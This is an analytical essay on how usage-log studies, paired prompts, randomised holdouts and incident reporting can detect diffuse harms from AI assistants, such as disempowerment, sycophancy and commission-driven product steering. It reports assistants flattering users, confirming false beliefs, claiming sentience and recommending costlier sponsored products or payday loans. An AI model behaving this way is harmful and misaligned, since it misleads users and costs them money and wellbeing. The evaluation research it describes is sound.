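If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. But small, diffuse harms are more likely to be found among the mild cases. At a rate of 1 in 60, a user who has 900 conversations over ten months would have about 15 with mild reality distortion potential, or more if she often discusses personal matters. Sharma and colleagues examined only the moderate and severe cases in detail, so they reported little about what the mild ones were like.

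The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for example during a crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, attachment in 1 in 1,200, dependence in 1 in 2,500 and deference to authority in 1 in 3,900. Distortion potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe. Part of that link may arise because the same model rated both from the same transcript, so one alarming feature of a conversation could have raised all its ratings.

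More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard with only four levels, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. Severe cases are so rare that one false alarm in every 2,000 ordinary conversations would account for about two-thirds of the conversations rated as severe reality distortion. On the other hand, the first filter wrongly removed just over a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues describe their figures as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

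### Mostly personal conversations

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. (The figure is closer to 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary.) The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use the assistant for. Suppose 10% of conversations are personal and have a rate of 8%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%, so the overall rate is 1.25%. If the number of other conversations then doubles because programmers use the assistant more, the overall rate falls to 0.9%, although personal conversations are as risky as before. A company that tracks this kind of harm over time should report the rate for each topic separately.

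In the reality distortion cases, Claude more often validated what users already believed than invented something false. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which Claude could not know. In most of these cases the distortion grew during the conversation because the user built on each confirmation. The value and action cases usually stayed at about the same level. In some action cases, Claude wrote dozens of complete romantic messages and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. These patterns come from Claude's descriptions of groups of conversations, so the proportions are rougher than the rates in the table.

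### Is it disempowering to ask for a script?

Someone who dreads turning people down might ask Claude to write a polite refusal, send it unchanged and feel relieved. If she did this regularly, the study could count her conversations as having moderate action distortion potential, even though she got what she wanted. Critics can reasonably object that this is delegation, which adults are entitled to do.

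Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars once GPS is available. They care whether a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect her values.

They also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, or signs in the conversation that a distortion had occurred. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs of distorted action like these appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of distorted belief in 0.048%. The published figures imply that only about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential showed these signs, compared with about 10% for reality distortion.

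The true shares are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. But most people who asked for a script gave no sign of regretting it, which supports the critics' point that the rate of potential harm doesn't show how often harm occurs.

*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a related defence, that an assistant is only a tool like a map or a calculator. The author mostly accepts this but sees two differences. A map takes over only navigation, whereas an assistant can take over deciding what to do, which is most of what the author means by judgement. Someone with a bad map also learns from ending up in the wrong town, while a good assistant rarely fails obviously enough for its user to learn from it. The author therefore tries to write a first draft of important decisions before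 asking an assistant.

One script for an awkward message has little effect on a user's judgement, but a user who asks for one before every difficult conversation may stop exercising her own. To tell whether that matters to her, researchers would have to ask her later or compare her with similar people who write their own messages.

### Why did the rate rise?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

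The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, whereas a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

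Better models could also produce such a rise without any increase in harm. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 600 are complaints about broken code and 20 have disempowerment potential. The rate is 2%. If a new model writes better code and those complaints fall to 100, the same 20 conversations make up 4% of the remaining 500. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations. A fixed random sample of conversations from each month would have removed the effect of changes in who gives feedback, but not the effect of changes in who uses Claude or what they disclose.

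### Approval before regret

In the same feedback sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true across topics, so higher ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it. When there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that didn't fit her values, the thumbs-up rate was well below average. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

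These results are consistent with each other if users rate a conversation poorly only once they recognise a problem. Someone who sends a cruel message and loses a friend has a reason to blame the assistant, but a user who now believes her neighbours are spying on her may be grateful to it for confirming her suspicions.

The fall in approval is partly a result of how cases were identified, though. One of the main signs that a user had acted against her values was expressing regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. A user who acted on the same advice and was pleased with the result would probably not have been counted. The finding therefore doesn't show that people generally become less satisfied after following Claude's advice.

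The higher approval beforehand is also only a correlation, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this in experiments that assigned replies at random, and people still rated the flattering ones higher.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training might reward such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used one of Anthropic's preference models, a kind of reward model, to pick the best answer. As the number of answers to choose from grew, disempowering ones would have been picked more often if the preference model favoured them and less often if it penalised them. Their share hardly changed, so training with this preference model would neither encourage disempowering answers much nor eliminate them.

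### OpenAI's heaviest voice users

OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT logs, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, followed individual users. It was published with the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The researchers ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Some classifiers labeled signs in the user's messages, such as seeking support, and others labeled signs in the assistant's, such as using a pet name. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, which they linked to an internal identifier for each user.

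The study focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Anyone among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the three months. The detailed analysis covers the about 6,000 group members who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

Most of the 6,000 users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. A sample of one conversation per user could not have identified this small group.

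To see how people changed, the researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a classifier each day, then fitted a straight line through the daily shares for each user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or fell, but a minority rose.

Some of the lines would rise by chance. If a user had three voice conversations a day for 14 days, each with a constant 20% chance of triggering a classifier, her line would still rise by 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. The falling lines could be misleading too, because people joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use and may have just returned to normal. The researchers also knew nothing about events in users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused any real change.

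A survey gave some support to the classifiers. OpenAI received 4,076 responses from heavy voice users and a random group of other voice users. Among the roughly 400 respondents whose conversations OpenAI could also analyse, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where voice mode was at first exclusively available.

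### Newer counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figure for users is more informative here because a person who sends hundreds of ordinary messages can still be dependent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

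Even the weekly figure doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. Over a year, the share of users affected could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week. The lower figure would suggest a small group in lasting difficulty, and the higher one many people who each had one bad week. OpenAI could distinguish the two by linking its weekly results. It cautions that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

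*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) measured sycophancy in Claude's conversations with users. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these requests overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was also about twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back.

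Anthropic used these results to improve its next models, writing training examples based on the ways people had pressed Claude about relationships. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships in this test, though other changes to the model may have contributed. Anthropic also can't tell from transcripts whether users followed the advice or whom they would otherwise have asked.

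### What a single transcript leaves out

The disempowerment study's main weakness for finding slow harms is that Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, partly to protect privacy. In the reassurance case, Claude might receive a "mild" rating every evening for six months. The study would count about 180 mild conversations without showing that they all involved the same person or that she was seeing less of her friends.

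Sampling one conversation per user, as in the study of personal guidance, makes this problem worse. It is good practice for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it removes from the data the repetition that makes small harms serious.

Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time. It suggests that studying users instead of conversations could help it build safeguards that respond to those patterns.

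If a company linked a user's sessions, it could see whether she asks for reassurance more often each month, whether the assistant challenges her less, and whether she mentions other people less. It could also compare how she changes after a model update with how users who receive the update later change over the same period. It still wouldn't see her life outside the app. In Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional support, users' messages usually became slightly more positive by the end of a conversation. But the two-week trial with students showed that this kind of lift in mood may not reduce loneliness.

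### The privacy cost of linking sessions

Conversations linked to the same user reveal much more than a single conversation. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information, and 3.6% posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they mentioned a stigmatised illness together with a name or precise location.

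Removing names from logs doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, deleted messages in which users stated their age, gender or country, then asked a model to guess those details from the rest of each user's history. The model guessed correctly for some users, but it misidentified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Wrong guesses can also cause harm, for instance if an advertiser or insurer acts on them.

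A company can reduce the risk by doing what OpenAI did in its voice study, where software attached labels to a user's identifier and researchers didn't keep the text. But the labels are sensitive too, because a list of the weeks in which someone seemed lonely, dependent or suicidal is close to a medical record. Studying years of use would mean keeping that list long after the company had deleted the conversations. Companies could reduce this privacy risk by asking volunteers for permission, deleting the identifiers when a study ends and publishing results only for large groups. Volunteers may differ from other users, but their histories would at least be complete.

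### How outsiders can get data

Companies decide which studies of their logs to publish, and nobody outside can check them against the original conversations. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share in earlier research. Researchers can use these to compare 52 models from different companies, but with only about five conversations per user, they can't follow most people over time.

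Researchers can also ask people to donate their full chat histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the histories of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or about 20,600 messages per person. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Both these claims and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers can't tell whether these topics prolonged the conversations or came up because people kept talking. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it also can't show how many heavy users have similar conversations without being harmed.

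Donors choose what to share, and much of it may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing those that were too short or consisted of role-play unrelated to the user's real identity.

European law gives researchers two more ways to get usage data. Data-protection rules entitle people to a copy of their personal data, which they can share with researchers. The Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must use the data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. Lawmakers wrote the Act's data-access rules mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and the rules cover an assistant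 only if the European Commission designates it as one of these very large services.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, the groups chose the questions and could publish unflattering results, but they received only counts and descriptions. They first tested their questions on public conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users, who ask for different things, and the groups could not read the transcripts to find out why.

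Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them, and the specialists failed. The company's privacy assessment relies partly on each study using a separate random sample. Anthropic says it would have to revisit that assessment before supporting research that follows people over time.

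## Aggregate metrics compared with incident-by-incident testing

Studies of usage logs produce aggregate metrics, such as the share of conversations in which an assistant flatters the user. Red-teaming and most benchmarks evaluate one answer at a time. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

Suppose that in 3% of its answers, a shopping assistant recommends a product that costs $4 more than an equally good alternative, because the seller pays the assistant's developer a commission. Each user asks 30 shopping questions a month and follows a quarter of those recommendations. The average user loses 30 × 0.03 × 0.25 × $4 = $0.90 a month. If the assistant has 10 million users, together they lose $9 million a month.

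### What each approach would find

A red team reads 500 of the answers, of which about 15 are steered. In one, the assistant recommends a $44 kettle over a $40 one and praises its handle. That recommendation is defensible, as are the other 14. Even without payments, the assistant would recommend the more expensive of two products in about 100 of the 500 answers, so the red team can't tell which recommendations the payments caused and would probably pass all 500.

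Approval ratings wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the user gets a good kettle and has no reason to complain. Spending data might reveal it if the company gave a random group of users a version that ignores payments. If monthly spending has a standard deviation of $200, a loss of $0.90 is an effect of d = 0.0045, and detecting it takes about 775,000 people per group. A better metric is the difference between what each user paid and the price of the cheapest equivalent product. If that difference has a standard deviation of $10, about 1,900 people per group are enough.

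The developer could also find the tilt before launch with paired prompts, two versions of a request that differ in only one respect. A tester asks each of 1,000 shopping questions twice. In one version the seller of the more expensive product pays the commission, and in the other the seller of something unrelated does.

| Recommendation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Cheaper product both times | 750 |
| Dearer product both times | 180 |
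| Dearer product only when its seller pays | 50 |
| Dearer product only when its seller doesn't pay | 20 |

The assistant's replies vary, so some pairs would differ even if payments had no influence, but those differences would go in each direction about equally often. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 50 to 20 less than once in 1,000 tests. The difference of 30 pairs is the 3% tilt, although any one of the 50 could have differed by chance.

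### Paired tests on real models

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with flights. They gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged but did not order them to favour airlines that paid a commission. Each model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price. They picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias for or against an airline would not distort the results. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

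A red team would notice tilts that large within minutes. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. The margin of error at that size is up to 10 percentage points, so the test would miss a tilt of 3 points.

Counting how often a model picks a promoted product can also hide how much extra the model would have a user pay for it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to choose between two matched products, one of which had a sales message, such as a claim about popularity. They alternated which product had the message and which came first, then raised the promoted product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of the tests, models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the six messages looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to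 offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

A tester could use the same method, with a commission in place of the sales message, to estimate how much extra the assistant would let users pay.

Paired tests can miss steering that happens before the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes a platform that steers users through the questions its assistant asks. For example, if the paying seller's headphones have the longest battery life, the assistant asks about battery life and not about comfort. The user answers truthfully, and a second model, which is given no information about the payment, recommends the headphones that fit her answer, although she cares more about comfort. To catch this, the tester has to change who pays before the first question and rerun the whole conversation.

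### Where incident testing is stronger

Some harms are so clear that a developer who read a single harmful answer would know what to fix, without any statistics. One example comes from *Just Ask for a Table*, in which Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models by repeating the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such a lender or loan in all 200 of their answers, and ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted keywords, so these totals include a few warnings against the loans.

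Incident testing also works before launch, so nobody has to suffer the harm first. A tester who finds a bad answer can remove one instruction and rerun the prompt to see whether the fault disappears, which helps identify the cause. The developer can then keep the prompt and test every later version with it.

A specific example also helps hold a company accountable. A judge can read a transcript and ask who wrote the instruction that produced it. In the Amazon case, images of the checkout pages proved one violation without an estimate of how many people had joined Prime by mistake.

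However, testers usually find only the behaviours they think to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update. Adding a test for each new fault helps with the next release, but it wouldn't catch the 15 answers like the kettle one, because each would pass any reasonable test of a single reply.

### Where aggregates are stronger, and how they mislead

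An aggregate metric can show how common a behaviour is and whether it is increasing, for instance with a cumulative-sum chart. If the company also measures what happens to users, it can detect outcomes that don't appear in any transcript, such as money wasted or dinners eaten alone. The company doesn't need to have anticipated the fault. A rise in how much users overpay would be a warning sign whether the cause was a commission, a bad product database or a model that had learned to prefer famous brands.

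But the company could not tell from the metric which of these causes was responsible. The metric could also rise because a competitor cut its prices or because wealthier people joined the service. The company would need a paired test or a randomised experiment to identify the cause.

Averages can also hide large losses to a few users. Suppose 10% of the shopping assistant's users follow every steered recommendation and the rest follow one in six. The average loss is still $0.90 a month, but the first group loses $3.60 each and everyone else loses $0.60. Wu and colleagues found a real difference between groups of users. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose jobs suggested a high income and 49% of those whose jobs suggested a low one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%, so its overall rate was not a good estimate for either group.

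A wrong measurement can be more misleading than no measurement. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found that models concealed the sponsorship in only 3% of the relevant answers, compared with about 96% in the original study. The model that judged the answers had also been given the assistants' private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. In another test, the judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict, which produced a sponsored rate of 4.7% where the earlier results implied about 65%. Both mistakes made the assistants look better than they were. The researchers caught them only by comparing their results with published figures, which a company measuring a new harm would not have.

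Even a carefully balanced test can give a misleading average. Buecheler and colleagues point out that if a tester alternates the order of two products, a model that always picks the first option will choose each product half the time. The model would look neutral, even though a platform could control its choices by deciding which product to list first.

### Influence that users like

Both approaches depend on someone deciding that an influence is bad, and users may disagree. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, or their "revealed preference". On this view, a user who follows the assistant's recommendations, rates them highly and comes back the next week has shown that she likes the service, and a researcher who calls its influence harmful is being paternalistic by putting his judgement of her interests above her own.

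This argument is fairly weak for the shopping assistant, since hardly anyone wants to pay $4 more for an equally good kettle. It is stronger for warmth and flattery, since more than half of participants in the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues most wanted to continue with the flattering assistant.

Critics reply that choices are poor evidence when the assistant has shaped them. Li and colleagues note that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. People can also approve of an answer at the time and regret it later.

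Both sides can cite the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues. People who shopped with an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than those who used a search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it soon. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, some people gave theirs up for a dollar, even in the group that had seen warnings and "Sponsored" labels throughout.

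Most people who had kept a sponsored book did not change their minds, which supports revealed preference. The fact that some did supports the critics, though some participants may have given up a book they liked because they resented the manipulation. Only a dollar was at stake, so the result may not apply to bigger decisions, such as taking out a loan or getting married.

A company could collect better evidence by telling a random group of users about the commissions and giving them a switch that turns steering off. Steering should start on for half of these users and off for the other half. If nearly everyone keeps the setting they started with, their choices are weak evidence of what they want. If most choose to have steering on, and three months later are as happy with their purchases as a comparison group that never had it, critics of steering will find the charge of paternalism hard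 to answer. If most choose to have it off, or regret more of their purchases than the comparison group does, the critics have the better case.

For flattery, the critics would need to show that people assigned to a flattering assistant later make worse decisions or have worse relationships than those assigned to a neutral one. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some initial evidence, but it found only a small drop in social satisfaction. Even strong evidence might not settle whether a company should offer a flattering assistant, because some informed users might accept worse relationships for the comfort of an agreeable assistant, just as some smokers accept the risk of cancer.

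Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by proposing an optional mode that developers would train for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and she could overrule it. This answers much of the objection about paternalism, but the people who most need a less agreeable assistant may be the least likely to choose one.

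Another option is to give users better information. Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Asking for a table doesn't override anyone's choice, but it helps only people who know to ask. A developer could provide the table by default.

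### How drug-safety monitoring combines the two

Medicine already combines reports of single incidents into aggregate evidence. Trials before approval are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after a product goes on sale. In the United States, patients and doctors can report suspected vaccine reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI.

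Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Early in the vaccine rollout, doctors published reports on individual patients. These reports showed that the problem deserved attention, but not how common it was or who was at risk, and people discussed it as a danger to everyone. Researchers later analysed reports in VAERS, the US database of adverse events after vaccination, and found that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think a routine breakdown by age and sex could have identified this group sooner.

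A single report to VAERS proves little, because some people develop myocarditis without a vaccine. Analysts look for reactions that people report more often than the usual rate would predict. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of reports about this product that mention the problem / share of reports about similar products that mention it

If 3% of complaints about one shopping assistant mention overpriced recommendations, compared with 1% for other assistants, that threefold difference is a reason to investigate. It doesn't measure how often users are harmed, because most people never report anything and a news story can prompt thousands of complaints in a week.

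Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to answer the customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

Complaints on social media are also an unreliable substitute. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was quick to withdraw its sycophantic update partly because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. A fault that affects few people, or a dull one such as recommending a slightly expensive kettle, would not spread that way.

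For an assistant, a company could investigate a complaint in five steps.

| Step | In the shopping example | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Collect complaints | Forty users say the assistant favours expensive kettles | There may be a fault |
| Run paired prompts | The split is 50 to 20 in favour of the paying seller | Payments change the recommendations |
| Measure the rate in logs | The share of dearer recommendations rose from 20% to 23% after the commission began | The tilt also occurs in real use |
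| Run a randomised holdout | Users whose assistant ignores payments overpay by $0.90 less a month | The tilt costs users money |
| Follow up with users | Three months later, both groups say whether they regret their purchases | Whether the users themselves mind |

This is easier than monitoring vaccines in one respect, because a tester can ask an assistant the same question with and without the payment, whereas a patient can't be both vaccinated and unvaccinated. The later steps are harder, especially for harms such as loneliness that have many other causes.

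The company should also share its findings with the testers. Once it has confirmed the tilt, it can run the 1,000 pairs on every new version before launch. If the logs show that the tilt is worst for people buying medical equipment, red-teamers can test that area next.

A company that runs the system itself knows when it changed its assistant and can correct a fault immediately, but Dai and colleagues warn that it might ignore unwelcome results. An outside body has less data and can't change the product, though it can bring pressure through the press or the courts. Dai and colleagues give the example of FairFare, which collected pay records from ride-hailing drivers to check whether companies were underpaying them. Its statistics helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation.

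### Who requires or proposes it

In September 2026 California adopted Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots and is named after a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI. According to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026), companion chatbots can include general-purpose assistants that sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service tools, so a retailer's shopping assistant would probably be exempt.

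The law requires several of the steps above, but only to protect children. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), a California news site, from July 2027 companies must assess the risks to children before launching or substantially changing a chatbot. Companies must also let the public report incidents to them and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from excessively flattering children, suggesting that children need to return often, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Independent audits begin by 2029 and repeat every two years, though companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

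These rules address slow harms more directly than most. The auditor has to report on the company's policies, its safeguards and its tests of those safeguards, but isn't required to report how often children encountered a harmful pattern or how they fared afterwards.

Other US states require less. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to crises and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. A company can meet most of these duties one conversation at a time.

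Broader monitoring rules exist but are not specific to small harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the generative AI guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for monitoring after release. Companies can draw on usage data, data from applications built on the model, and incident reports. For psychological harm, *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) finds that such monitoring is still rare except for acute dangers such as suicide, which are more visible and expose developers to lawsuits.

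Several researchers propose combining the methods. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose that outside evaluators use automated simulations, expert red-teaming and monitoring after release, with separate standards for six stages of life. They argue that tests built around a typical adult miss harms to children and older people. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar combination for medical AI, in which developers watch for drift, adopting organisations watch how people use the product, and both sets of findings guide the next version. Even in medicine, practice is well behind these proposals. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration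 had a plan for monitoring after release.

### What it would cost

Public estimates of the cost are vague. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) examined an April draft of Adam's Law. Under that draft, the state's attorney general would have collected complaints, given researchers access to anonymised audit data and published a yearly report. The committee expected "significant" costs to write the regulations and "major" yearly costs for the report, but gave no dollar figures. Under the final law, companies themselves receive the incident reports.

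A rough calculation for the shopping assistant suggests that checking one suspected harm need not be expensive. All the prices here are invented.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2,000 answers for the paired test, at 5 cents each | $100 |
| 10,000 logged answers labelled by hand, at $1 each | $10,000 |
| Commission lost on 2,000 holdout users over three months | $4,000 |
| Follow-up survey of 4,000 users, at $10 each | $40,000 |
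| Total | $54,100 |

Staff time and privacy protection would add to this cost, but even ten times the total would be small beside the $9 million that users lose each month. Psychological harms cost more to study because researchers have to follow people for longer and ask them more questions. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, participant payments alone were about $98,000. A company would also have to repeat the work for other suspected harms and for major new versions of the assistant.

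Acting on the result is the larger cost for the company. The steered recommendations lead to 2.25 million purchases a month. If each earns the company an extra $3 in commission, ending the steering would cost it $6.75 million a month.
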